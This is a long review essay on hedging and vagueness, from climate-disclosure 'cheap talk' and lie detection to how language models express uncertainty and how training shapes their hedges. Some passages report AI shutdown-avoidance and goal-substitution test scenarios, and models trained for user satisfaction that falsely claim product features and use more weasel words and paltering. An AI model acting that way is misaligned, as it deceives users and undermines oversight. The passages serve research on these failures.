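If an annual report has 20 passages that promise climate action and 15 of them are vague, its index is 0.75. *Fine-tuning ClimateBert transformer with ClimaText for the disclosure analysis* (2023) summarises early work in which Bingler and colleagues used the same family of language models to study companies that had endorsed a set of international recommendations on reporting climate risks. They concluded that the endorsements were mostly cheap talk, because the companies chose to report mainly risks that mattered little to their finances. Companies whose large investors pressed them about climate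 change had less cheap talk. A 2024 paper by the group also links a higher index to faster growth in emissions. This is a correlation, but better evidence than most, because it compares companies' wording with something they did.

Specific statements don't always commit a company to anything. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) found that 77.6 per cent of the companies it studied made specific, verifiable climate disclosures, including 42.9 per cent of those that had made no climate commitment. A company can state the exact capacity of the solar panels on its headquarters without promising anything about its factories. The cheap talk index covers only commitments, so such details earn no credit.

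### What liars leave out

Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people who lie about what they did. According to *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars*, liars think a detailed story is more convincing, but an investigator may check the details. One solution is to give plenty of details that nobody can check. In an example from *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, a suspect's claim that she was alone in her kitchen is harder to check than a claim that she was on the number 25 bus.

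Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and their colleagues developed the verifiability approach, which counts the checkable details in a statement. *Verbal Lie Detection* treats a person's activity as checkable if someone she names took part in it or saw it, a camera recorded it, or it left a trace such as a phone call or receipt.

Two reviews that pooled the experiments support the main prediction that truth-tellers give more checkable details than liars. The average difference was 0.49 standard deviations across 28 comparisons in *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach*, and 0.42 across 20 comparisons, covering 1,532 people, in *The verifiability approach* (2021). Neither review found that the number of uncheckable details reliably distinguished liars from truth-tellers.

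These differences are modest. If the counts for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.49 means a randomly chosen truth-teller gives more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar about 64 per cent of the time. Someone who used the best cut-off to sort equal numbers of liars and truth-tellers would be right about 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.

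The gap between truth-tellers and liars in how many checkable details they gave was larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi and smaller when people had an incentive to seem credible. The effect of incentives is worrying because liars outside the laboratory usually have one. The gap also grows when the interviewer asks for details that investigators can check, since truth-tellers can usually supply more of them. Both reviews recommend more replications, and the 2021 review also recommends tests outside the laboratory.

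Later experiments have found the same pattern, but their figures need careful interpretation. In *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception*, truth-tellers mentioned an average of 6.09 checkable sources and liars 2.66. The reported effect size is 0.82, but those averages and their spread imply one above 2, far larger than the reviews found. South Asian participants gave fewer checkable details in their first language (4.12) than others did in their second (5.29), so a low count can reflect how someone speaks as well as whether she is lying.

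A writer who carelessly omits sources, or who is evasive, may believe everything he writes. But the experiments suggest that checkable details are better evidence of honesty than detail in general, because someone who gives a false one risks being caught.

### Why accuracy alone rewards vagueness

A vague claim is at least as likely to be true as a specific claim that implies it. If profits rose 7.2 per cent, it is also true that they rose between 5 and 10 per cent, and that they rose. A program that rewards writers only for being right will therefore favour "profits rose", while rewarding only specificity will favour "profits rose 7.2 per cent in the third quarter", even if the writer invented the figure.

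Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, score answers on both correctness and specificity. A correct answer earns between 0 and 1, depending on how many possibilities it rules out. A wrong answer earns −1, and giving no answer earns 0.

We can apply their score to the bicycle maker by imagining a journalist who hasn't seen its accounts. Its third-quarter profits could have changed by any of 1,000 amounts, in steps of a tenth of a percentage point. Of these, 500 are rises and about 50 are rises of 5 to 10 per cent. A claim that leaves *n* possibilities open earns log(1,000/*n*) / log(1,000) if it is true. The second column shows the chances the journalist estimates from what she has heard.

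| Claim about the third quarter | Chance it is true | Score if true | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Profits rose" | 95% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "Profits rose 5 to 10%" | 85% | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| "Profits rose 7.2%" | 10% | 1.00 | −0.80 |

The range is her best choice. The company's accountant is 99 per cent sure of the exact figure and would average 0.98 by giving it, so the range would be needlessly vague for him. The right level of detail, like the right strength of hedge, depends on what the writer knows.

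It also depends on the penalty for being wrong. If the journalist lost five points instead of one for a wrong claim, all three claims would average below zero and she would do best to write nothing.

### Less precise answers from language models

Language models often give more detail than they can get right. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) points out that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" both correctly answer when Barack Obama was born, but standard tests check answers against only one level of detail. The paper introduces a method that combines several answers from a model into one that fits them all. For example, if the answers give different days in 1961, the model replies "1961". The method raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average when the test accepted correct answers at any level of detail.

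Ellinger and Groh show how much vagueness alone can raise accuracy. When they reduced the dates of birth and death one model gave to just the year, its accuracy rose from 38 to 75 per cent. Their smallest model reached 87 per cent when they reduced its dates to the century. Yet that model averaged only 0.03 on their score, because a century gives the reader so little information.

Models can also make claims absurdly vague to make them safer. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims to match a required level of confidence. In the examples they show, it left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level. But at a higher level of confidence, it changed the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994 to a claim that his birthday was "not a typical or common birthdate", which hardly anyone could prove wrong. A model without this training, given a similar task,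 often just replaced names with "someone" or "something".

Telling a model to be careful may not work. Gong and colleagues had a small model write biographies and checked how many had at least 90 per cent of their facts correct. With no instruction about accuracy, 5.5 per cent met that standard. The share fell to 3.8 per cent when they told the model to include only information it was 90 per cent confident of, and rose to 12.6 per cent after they trained it on examples with the doubtful facts removed.

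Goren and colleagues keep doubtful claims but make them less precise. Their method splits an answer into claims and prompts the model for its confidence in each. The model then writes a series of vaguer versions of each doubtful claim, and the method selects the most specific one that passes a set confidence level. "Born on July 24, 1897" might become "born in July 1897" or "born in 1897". When both approaches kept the same amount of information, biographies edited this way had on average about 21 per cent fewer unsupported claims than biographies with the doubtful claims deleted. On a second set of questions, the improvement was 13 per cent.

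Making a claim slightly more specific can make it false. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard said that the James Webb telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value as the mistake drew attention. Goren and colleagues point out that "has taken pictures" would have been true.

A less precise claim can also tell readers more than a precise one with a hedge. Ellinger and Groh give the example "probably March 10, 1879", which doesn't show whether the writer doubts the day, the month or the year. "In 1879" shows what the writer is willing to assert, and a program that counts hedging words would find none in it. A writer can also combine the two, as in "in 1879, probably in March".

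Ellinger and Groh trained models to choose how much detail to give. They asked each model each question 20 times and taught it to give the most precise answer that at least 16 of its replies supported. On their score, the three smaller models then did better than with a fixed level of detail, though for one the gain on dates was negligible. The largest model did worse. On questions outside its training, it often replaced "I don't know" with a wrong answer.

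This training rewards consistent answers whether or not they are true. If a model gives the same wrong date of birth in 16 of 20 replies, it learns to state that date exactly.

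## Can software tell an evasive hedge from a careful one?

Judging which hedges are honest across millions of documents requires software, because nobody can read them all. Some programs match words against a list, others learn from sentences that people have labelled, and the newest use a language model to apply a written definition. All of them are better at finding hedges than at identifying their purpose.

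### Matching words against a list

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four language models who was at fault in 2,939 personal disputes from Reddit. To measure how confident the models' explanations sounded, they made a list of twelve hedges:

- "seem" and "appear", with any ending;
- "might", "could" and "may";
- "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably" and "likely";
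- "unclear" and "uncertain".

They also listed seven boosters, words such as "clearly" and "definitely" that strengthen a claim. Their score is

(boosters − hedges) / words × 100.

A 50-word explanation with one booster and three hedges therefore scores −4. The program matches whole words, so the "may" in "maybe" doesn't count separately. It ignores texts of fewer than 20 words, and any listed word with "not", "never" or another negation among the three words before it. The negation rule correctly stops "not clearly" from counting as confident, but it would also exclude the hedge in "She did not lie, perhaps."

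Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but none of the 200 random examples they read expressed any doubt. A model that writes "Your reaction is reasonable" is giving a firm verdict. The researchers warn that their choice of hedge words may not suit other kinds of text.

They also acknowledge that their program treats a word with several meanings the same way every time. Suppose a landlord puts up three notices of 20 words each. When he writes the last one, he has already decided to switch the boiler off permanently on Monday.

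| Notice | What "may" does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Tenants may keep one cat or one small dog in each flat if they pay the deposit before moving in." | gives permission | −5 |
| "The boiler may fail this winter because its pump is fifteen years old and leaked twice in the past month." | expresses real doubt | −5 |
| "Some residents may experience changes to their heating while we review a range of options for the building's future needs." | hides a decision | −5 |

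Each notice contains one hedge from the list and no boosters, so all three get the same uncertainty score, even though one gives tenants permission to keep a cat and another expresses the landlord's belief that the boiler is about to break.

More elaborate rules can correct some of these mistakes. Ningrum and colleagues built a system called UnScientify, which matches patterns of words and then checks the rest of the sentence, because a sentence can contain a hedge but leave no doubt, as in "It was possible that the drug harmed the liver, but our trial rules this out". It is also designed to identify whether the doubt belongs to the authors or to an earlier study they are describing. It was right about 81 per cent of the time, better than the large language models they compared it with. But they found some of their sentences by searching for known hedging words, which may have favoured a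 program that matches word patterns.

### Learning from labelled sentences

The 2010 CoNLL competition used biological research papers and hand-labelled Wikipedia paragraphs. It covered both cues (the words that express uncertainty) and their scope (the part of the sentence they affect). In "The pump is old and may fail", the cue is "may", and its scope includes the failure but not the pump's age. A program that ignored scope might mark the pump's age as uncertain too.

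*You Should Probably Read This* (Katerenchuk and Levitan, 2024) describes how two linguists independently marked the cues and a third reviewed their differences. The cues included auxiliary verbs such as "may", other verbs, adjectives, adverbs and conjunctions, as well as weasel words in the Wikipedia text. Each sentence was labelled "certain" or "uncertain", and 77 per cent were labelled "certain".

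A program trained on such labels can use the surrounding words, so it could in principle learn that "may" in a rule about pets gives permission. The best earlier results that Katerenchuk and Levitan cite are F-scores of 0.862 for the biomedical text and 0.675 for Wikipedia. The table shows how several programs did on the Wikipedia sentences.

| Program | F-score on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Flags every sentence as uncertain | about 0.37 |
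| Sees only each word's part of speech | 0.557 |
| Winner of the 2010 competition | 0.602 |
| Best earlier result cited | 0.675 |
| Katerenchuk and Levitan's combined program | 0.697 |

The second program used only the sequence of parts of speech in a sentence, such as a noun followed by an auxiliary and a verb, without the words themselves. It still performed almost as well as the competition winner. Much of what these programs learn may therefore be the typical grammar of an uncertain sentence.

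Katerenchuk and Levitan attribute the gap between biology text and Wikipedia text mainly to weasel words. Biologists tend to express doubt with a fairly small set of words, such as "may" and "suggests". But Wikipedia accepts some weasel phrases if the article names the source elsewhere, and a program that reads one sentence at a time can't check whether it does.

Another of their programs scored 0.702, but they found it by trying every program on the test sentences, so luck may have helped. RoBERTa, a larger program already trained on a great deal of other text, scored only about 0.60 on their practice sentences. They suspect that roughly 10,000 training sentences were too few for complex programs. The paper appeared in 2024 but cites nothing published after 2020, so its scores are weak evidence of what current language models could do.

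According to Ningrum and colleagues, Khandelwal and Britto showed in 2020 that programs trained to find cues and scope together did better than programs trained on each task separately.

But even a program with a perfect score on this task wouldn't identify evasion, because the linguists labelled whether a sentence was uncertain, not whether its writer was avoiding something. It would label both the notice about the failing pump and the one about "changes to their heating" as uncertain.

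### Genuine doubt and performed hesitancy

Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tried to draw the missing distinction. He calls a marker of uncertainty genuine if it expresses how likely something is or shows what the claim rests on, as in "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond". Performed hesitancy sounds modest but doesn't tell the reader what is uncertain. It takes two forms:

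- phrases that call a subject complex without saying why, such as "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers";
- remarks that a claim depends on something, without saying what, such as "from a certain perspective".

Bakhshi compared 225 argumentative texts: 75 by human experts, 75 by other people and 75 by language models from four companies. All the human texts predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A language model labelled the markers.

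| Markers per 100 sentences | Experts | Other people | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Performed | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |

The models used genuine markers at a rate between the two human groups' rates, but they used performed ones about twice as often as either group. They also left the question open at the end of 24 per cent of their texts, compared with 2.7 per cent for experts and 8 per cent for other people. Bakhshi suggests that the models may have learned phrases like "remains an open question" as a way to finish an essay, whether or not the evidence settles the question.

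The prompts make these figures harder to interpret. Each one told the model to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", but nobody gave the human writers the same instructions. Bakhshi thinks the instruction about uncertainty probably reduced performed hesitancy, so ordinary model output would contain even more of it. But the instruction could also have increased it, because a model that has to discuss uncertainty may write "there are no easy answers" just to comply. Essays written without that instruction would help to settle which effect it had.

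Bakhshi didn't formally check the language model's labels against those of human readers. The scheme lists modal verbs only as markers of genuine uncertainty, so "may" can never count as performed, and the landlord who hides his decision about the boiler gets credit for being genuinely uncertain. The model also labels each sentence individually, so it may label "It's a complicated question" as performed even when the writer explains why in the next sentence.

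Still, Bakhshi's categories improve on a plain word count because they take into account whether the writer says what the doubt depends on, which a reader can check in the text.

### How far do people agree about weasel words?

If people can't agree on which hedges are evasive, software has no reliable answers to learn from or be tested on. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge whether replies from AI assistants contained weasel words. Their definition covers language that seems informative but is ambiguous, vague or evasive, and it mentions qualifiers such as "some" and "could", passives and anonymous authorities. The model also checked for empty rhetoric, claims without evidence, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

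To test the judge, Liang and colleagues chose 30 replies and recruited 1,200 people online. For each fault, ten people read the definition and said whether a reply had it. They measured agreement among the participants with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like the kappa scores for politicians' answers.

| Fault | Agreement among people (alpha) | Judge matched the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 70% |
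| Claims without evidence | 0.18 | 90% |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 70% |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 83% |

An alpha of 0.03 means that knowing whether one person found weasel words in a reply barely helped predict whether another person would. Ganter and Strube's annotators had reached 0.65 on a similar scale, but they followed guidelines and labelled many sentences. Each of Liang and colleagues' participants judged only one conversation and had no chance to develop a consistent standard.

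For weasel words, the judge matched the majority on 83 per cent of replies, but its agreement after allowing for chance was only 0.21. Together, these figures imply that the majority gave the same verdict on at least 25 of the 30 replies. A program that gave that verdict every time would have matched the majority at least as often as the judge did. The judge always agreed with the majority when at least eight of the ten people gave the same verdict, but a judge is least needed for those replies.

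In a second study, 300 people saw the judge's verdicts and reasons, and agreed with 90 per cent of the verdicts on weasel words. Liang and colleagues admit that seeing the verdict first probably influenced the participants. The result is somewhat reassuring because it shows that people find the judge's explanations acceptable, but they might also have accepted an explanation of the opposite verdict.

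Better training would probably make people more consistent about wording, but it would help them less with judging intent. Liang and colleagues' participants saw only the user's question and the assistant's reply. They didn't see the private instructions that told the assistant about, for example, a used car's misfiring engine, so they couldn't compare the hedge with what the assistant had been told.

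Researchers can classify nearly identical wording in opposite ways. Liang and colleagues illustrate weasel words with "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." Bakhshi's example of an appropriately cautious claim is "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair consolidation of declarative memory." Neither sentence names a study, and both use "suggest", "may" and "some". The sentence about sleep is more specific, since it says what is impaired. But most readers probably trust it more because they know that scientists study sleep and that salespeople want to sell things. Readers might be more suspicious of the same sentence if a salesperson had written it to sell mattresses.

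A language model could use such clues too, and could detect that the landlord gives a reason for doubting the boiler but none for the "changes" to the heating. It couldn't detect from the notice that he had already decided. If he really were still reviewing his options, the same words would be vague but not evasive in the same way.

### Hedging words and careful thinking

People agree much more when they look for something visible in the text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also studied models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Two people read 100 of these passages and marked where the model checked its own judgment. They labelled a check strong if it could have changed the verdict, and weak if the model only hedged without reconsidering. They agreed on 89.5 per cent of the labels, with a kappa of 0.77. "Perhaps I'm being too harsh" is a weak check unless the model then goes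 back to the facts, and a reader can see whether it does.

The researchers then had another language model label 9,819 passages. Alibaba's QwQ-32B hedged the most, with 3.91 hedges per 100 words, but only 14 per cent of its passages contained a strong check, compared with 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Counting hedging words can therefore be badly misleading, since a developer who treated them as a sign of careful thought would have picked the model that checked itself least. The comparison covered only three models, so it doesn't show that models that hedge more generally think less carefully. The labelling model also agreed only moderately to substantially with people about which checks were strong.

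The same caution applies to audits of how models behave. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to search for patterns in a model's answers while limiting the expected share of reported patterns that are false. One of its test questions is when a model answers without hedging words. A search like this might reveal that a model hedges about medicine but not history, which would be useful to an auditor but wouldn't show whether the model was less reliable about medicine.

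Suppose a model answers 100 questions, hedges 50 of its answers and gets 20 wrong. If all 20 mistakes are among the hedged answers, users can rely on the other 50. If each half contains ten mistakes, the hedges don't help users decide which answers to doubt. Counting hedged answers gives 50 in both cases, so an auditor can tell the cases apart only by checking which answers are right.

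## What would a language model learn from more hedged text?

A developer who upweights hedged text has to predict, before the model can be tested, which answers it will hedge, and presumably hopes it will hedge the ones it is likely to get wrong. But in pretraining a model only learns to predict words, so it learns to put "probably" where writers tend to put it, which is where they themselves were unsure.

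A writer's hedges reflect what the writer knew, which can differ from what the model knows. Suppose a local newspaper prints "The bakery on Mill Road closes at four." The reporter has read the sign on the door, so there is no reason to hedge. A model that saw this sentence once among billions may not have retained the time. If someone asks, it may still answer "The bakery closes at five", because people write about closing times without hedging. A model can also hedge when it has no need to. Hundreds of articles from before an election may say that the mayor "will probably" win, and a model could repeat the hedge even though it was also trained on reports of the result.

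Writers and language models can be unsure about the same things. Few people write about an obscure medieval battle, and those who do hedge a lot, so a model has little information about it and can copy their hedges. Hedged text could therefore teach a model something useful, but more copies of it wouldn't necessarily teach more.

### Multiplying the odds

Suppose writers hedge 60 per cent of the claims they doubt and 10 per cent of those they are sure of. If a developer then makes every hedged sentence appear four times as often in the training text, the odds of a hedge quadruple in both groups. The hedged share rises to 86 per cent for claims the writers doubt (from odds of 60:40 to 240:40) and to 31 per cent for claims they are sure of (from 10:90 to 40:90).

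If a model reproduces these rates and writes 100 claims of each kind, it will hedge 86 of the doubtful ones and 31 of the sure ones, so about 74 per cent of its hedged claims will be doubtful. At the original rates, it would have hedged 60 doubtful claims and 10 sure ones, making about 86 per cent of its hedged claims doubtful.

The developer wouldn't see this fall by inspecting the upweighted corpus. If the corpus began with 100 claims that writers doubted and 100 that they were sure of, its hedged claims now include 240 doubted ones and 40 sure ones, so writers still doubted 86 per cent of them. That share stays the same because doubted claims now outnumber sure ones in the whole corpus by 280 to 130. The mix of questions that users ask the model won't have shifted in the same way.

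| Hedged sentences appear | Doubtful claims with a hedge | Sure claims with a hedge | Hedged claims that are doubtful | Plain claims that are doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as often as before | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| 4 times as often | 86% | 31% | 74% | 17% |
| 20 times as often | 97% | 69% | 58% | 9% |

The last column shows that plain claims become more reliable as hedges become more common, which complicates the case against upweighting. A reader who treats every hedged claim as doubtful and every plain one as certain would be right 75 per cent of the time at the original rates, 77 per cent after fourfold upweighting and 64 per cent after twentyfold. Moderate upweighting therefore does no overall harm in this example, but heavy upweighting produces something like the nervous surveyor's report, with "appears to be" in nearly every sentence.

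Making plain claims safer would be useful, because people trust them. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people hard trivia questions with only the opening words of a model's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty.

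The calculation uses invented figures of 60 and 10 per cent and makes some generous assumptions. It assumes that all the hedges are equally strong, that the model isn't changed after pretraining, and that the developer copies single sentences. In practice, developers usually select whole documents, which would also add unhedged sentences and more text on the documents' subjects. The most doubtful assumption is that the model can tell risky claims from safe ones as well as the writers could. If it couldn't tell them apart at all, it would hedge both kinds equally often, and its hedges would be uninformative however many it used.

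Measured rates are much less favourable than the invented ones. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Their hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and their unhedged ones 40.2 per cent. If fourfold upweighting multiplied the odds in the same way here, the models would hedge about 57 per cent of wrong answers and 33 per cent of right ones, or 44 per cent of all answers instead of 17 per cent. Hedged answers would then be wrong 58 per cent of the time, and unhedged ones would still be wrong 34 per cent of the time.

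The same models were especially poor at hedging when the doubt came from the question. Some questions didn't specify what they referred to, like "Who won the final?" when nobody has mentioned a sport. Models had to guess to answer these questions, and 52.0 per cent of the answers were wrong. The models hedged wrong answers to incomplete questions only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones (27.3 against 22.3 per cent), a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions stated the model's assumption or pointed out that something was missing.

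### The nearest experiments

A short search found no experiment that upweighted hedged text and then checked which answers the model hedged. One may exist, but for now the evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of text.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the closest study, *Alignment Pretraining*, which tested whether text about AI changes how a model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For one model, they added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems are tempted to do things such as avoid shutdown but behave well. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions, including one in which an AI designing its successor can give it either the goals the developers specified or the AI's own.

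Adding the documents reduced how often the model chose the bad action from 45 to 9 per cent. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent. Adding documents only in the last tenth of training produced most of the benefit, so a developer could try something similar with hedged text without training a new model from scratch.

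Part of the effect survived later training. Tice and colleagues trained all their models further on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the added documents chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. But another model, trained on documents about AI systems behaving badly, chose badly more often than the ordinary model before the later training (51 against 45 per cent) and less often afterwards. A developer who saw a change in a model's hedging after pretraining therefore couldn't assume that it would persist in the finished model.

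Hedged text may also affect a model differently from the added documents. Those documents described what AI systems do, so a model that had to answer as an AI assistant could apply them directly. A surveyor's sentence such as "The chimney is probably stable" doesn't describe what AI systems do. A closer parallel would be documents in which an AI system says how sure it is and why, which is a much narrower category than hedged text in general.

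A model might also learn a hedged claim without its hedge, just as scientists sometimes drop hedges when they paraphrase. The same short search found no test of this with words like "may" or "probably", but *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested a much stronger warning. It trained models on invented documents containing false facts, and in some versions every document began with a disclaimer that its content was untrue. The disclaimers made models less likely to believe the most egregious falsehoods, but not the others. A "may" therefore seems unlikely to do much to stop a model from learning a claim as fact. However, a model might retain a hedge inside the sentence better than a notice at the top of the page, and calling a claim uncertain is different from calling it false.

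Other researchers trace a trained model's confidence back to its training text. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, asked models questions and then asked for the probability that each answer was right. They searched the training data for ten texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability. They estimated which texts had more influence on the stated probability by comparing how training on each text would change the model with how training on the model's own reply would change it.

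Xia and colleagues' score divides the number of comparisons won by texts on the question's subject by the number won by texts that merely resemble talk about confidence. It was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, but 0.78 for the 13-billion version. The larger model seems to have relied more on general talk about confidence than on texts about the question's subject, as one would expect if it had learned how confidence sounds. The evidence is indirect, because the models gave numbers instead of hedges and nobody retrained them without those texts. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates can be noisy and sometimes predict the effects of retraining badly.

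An older result suggests that models can associate hedges with something other than error. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on trivia questions. The model was right 42 per cent of the time when the researchers started its answer with "I'm certain it's", and 56 per cent with "I would need to double check but maybe it's". If GPT-3 had simply learned that hedged claims are more often wrong, the hedged opening should have led to worse answers. In a similar test about countries, the drop in accuracy came from verbs that treat a claim as true, such as "know". The researchers chose the openings, so the result doesn't show when GPT-3 would hedge on its own.

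### Training on explicit markers of doubt

Developers can also write doubt into the training text deliberately. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and other pages. In its main part, a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer every question. The text also includes the reasoning behind each answer, with symbols marking individual claims as certain or uncertain.

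The researchers trained four models on SYNTH and asked them about various subjects. They grouped the answers by whether the reasoning had more symbols for certainty or for uncertainty, and measured how many of the claims in each answer Wikipedia supported.

| Parameters | Average score, mostly "certain" | Average score, mostly "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 350 million | 0.35 | 0.25 |
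| 600 million | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 13 billion, 1 billion in use at a time | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The symbols predicted accuracy in every model but the smallest. The gap between these averages is widest at 350 million parameters and does not grow steadily with size, although *It's All Training* describes the separation as cleanest in the larger models. Models also gave fewer facts when they were uncertain. The number fell by about 15 to 20 per cent in the three larger models, and even the smallest went from 11.7 facts per subject to 10.6.

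These results count against the most pessimistic view of hedged text. A different model wrote the symbols in SYNTH with access to the Wikipedia passage, so they didn't record what the new models knew. The symbols still came to weakly predict the new models' mistakes, perhaps because questions that confuse one model often confuse another. But even when the largest model's reasoning was mostly marked "certain", Wikipedia supported only about half of its facts.

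The largest model also learned to decline to answer, doing so for 67 per cent of subjects outside its training articles and 20 per cent of those inside. A model of similar working size trained on ordinary web text declined for only 7 per cent of the outside subjects, but its training text probably covered many of them. The researchers attribute part of their models' precision to the questions that call for a refusal or a hedge, but they report no version of SYNTH without those questions. When they retrained the 600-million model without any of the written reasoning, its score on a test of truthfulness fell by 9.1 points. This also removed the symbols, so either change could have caused the drop.

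Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, avoid the problem of borrowed doubt by using the model's own answers. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, works on a model that can already hold a conversation:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. For each answer, calculate what share of the other nine don't contradict it.
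3. Add the phrase that people associate with that percentage. If six of the nine are consistent with the answer, the share is 67 per cent and the phrase is "likely".
4. Train the model on the hedged answers.

The score measures how well the strength of each hedge matched the model's consistency, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation. Three models scored 0.52 or 0.53 at first, and at most 0.59 when prompted to express uncertainty. After training on answers with the hedge worked into the sentence, they scored between 0.71 and 0.79. The largest of the three improved by about as much on two sets of questions it hadn't trained on, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

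Like Ellinger and Groh's training, the method relies on consistency, not truth. It can also produce hedges that are faithful but unhelpful. Asked who directed a film called *Two of Us*, one trained model answered that it was "unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". A person with that much doubt about the name would probably say she didn't know.

Hedges can also be corrected after a model has written them, without changing its training. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how confident an answer sounds, correct that estimate using answers already known to be right or wrong, and have a language model rewrite the answer with a hedge of the right strength. This improved the match between confidence and accuracy by up to 58 per cent on questions like those used for the correction. The method relies on evidence about which answers were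 right, which a corpus of other people's hedges doesn't contain.

### What later training does to hedges

A finished model's hedges may have little to do with its pretraining text. After pretraining, most developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people, or a program trained on people's ratings, rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If raters like evasive hedges, the model can learn them at this stage regardless of what was in its pretraining text.

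Liang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after this kind of training, with immediate user satisfaction as the goal. They used Marketplace, a set of 1,200 simulated shopping conversations. The assistant had full or partial information about each product's features, while the customer could see only the price. After the training, more than 80 per cent of replies got the top satisfaction rating, and weasel words had increased by 26.8 per cent. In a broader test with 100 assistant roles, weasel words increased by 9.9 per cent.

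False confidence increased at the same time. In a separate test with Llama-3-8b, the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted. When it had no information, the assistant originally left the matter uncertain 62.3 per cent of the time and claimed that the product had the feature 20.9 per cent of the time. After the training, those figures were 9.7 and 84.5 per cent. Because the training also added weasel words, a developer who measured only hedge density might have thought that the model had become more cautious.

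Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each fault harmed customers' decisions. Before the training, weasel words in a reply were associated with a drop of 0.15 in the study's measure of how well the customer did, with the other faults held equal. After the training, they were associated with a gain of 0.04, which could be due to chance. For paltering, the misleading use of true statements, the drop grew from 0.49 to 0.89. Weasel words became more common but apparently less harmful. They may still be harmful, because the estimate relies on a language model's labels for a fault that people could hardly agree on.

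 Both models are also small and old, dating from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

The evidence from Zhou and colleagues seems to point the other way. They found that versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from early in training expressed doubt more often than certainty, while versions trained on human feedback did the reverse. A program that scores answers for this kind of training gave plain answers an average of 4.03, answers that expressed certainty 0.82 and answers that expressed doubt −1.86. Human raters had a milder form of the same bias, with expressions of doubt appearing in 5.02 per cent of the texts they rejected and 4.47 per cent of those they chose.

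The two findings are compatible if raters dislike one kind of hedge and tolerate another. Zhou and colleagues counted phrases like "I'm not sure", which signal that the answer may be wrong. Liang and colleagues counted phrases like "may help improve results in some cases", which sound like good news. Training that discouraged the first and encouraged the second would produce both results. It would also fit Bakhshi's finding that models use empty hesitancy about twice as often as people do. But nobody has tested this explanation on a single set of models, and the two groups studied different training.

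Later training also affects how a model answers unfamiliar questions. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) describes research in which models gave such questions a default hedged answer, whose form depended on how the later training data had treated unfamiliar examples. If that holds generally, a modest number of examples showing a model how to respond to unfamiliar questions could matter more than a lot of hedged text in pretraining.

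Even the instructions in a prompt can change how much a model hedges. When Liang and colleagues told models to reason before answering, most of them used fewer weasel words. When they told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to serve both the user and a company with its own interests, the model's use of weasel words increased by 13.9 per cent. A fair test of hedged pretraining text would therefore have to keep the later training and the prompts the same.

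### Do different hedges mean different things?

A developer might also hope that more hedged text would teach a model to distinguish degrees of doubt, so that "possibly" marked a less certain claim than "probably". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such distinctions in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. The models didn't have to use hedges as people do. A model that consistently reserved "perhaps" for answers with very high confidence would pass.

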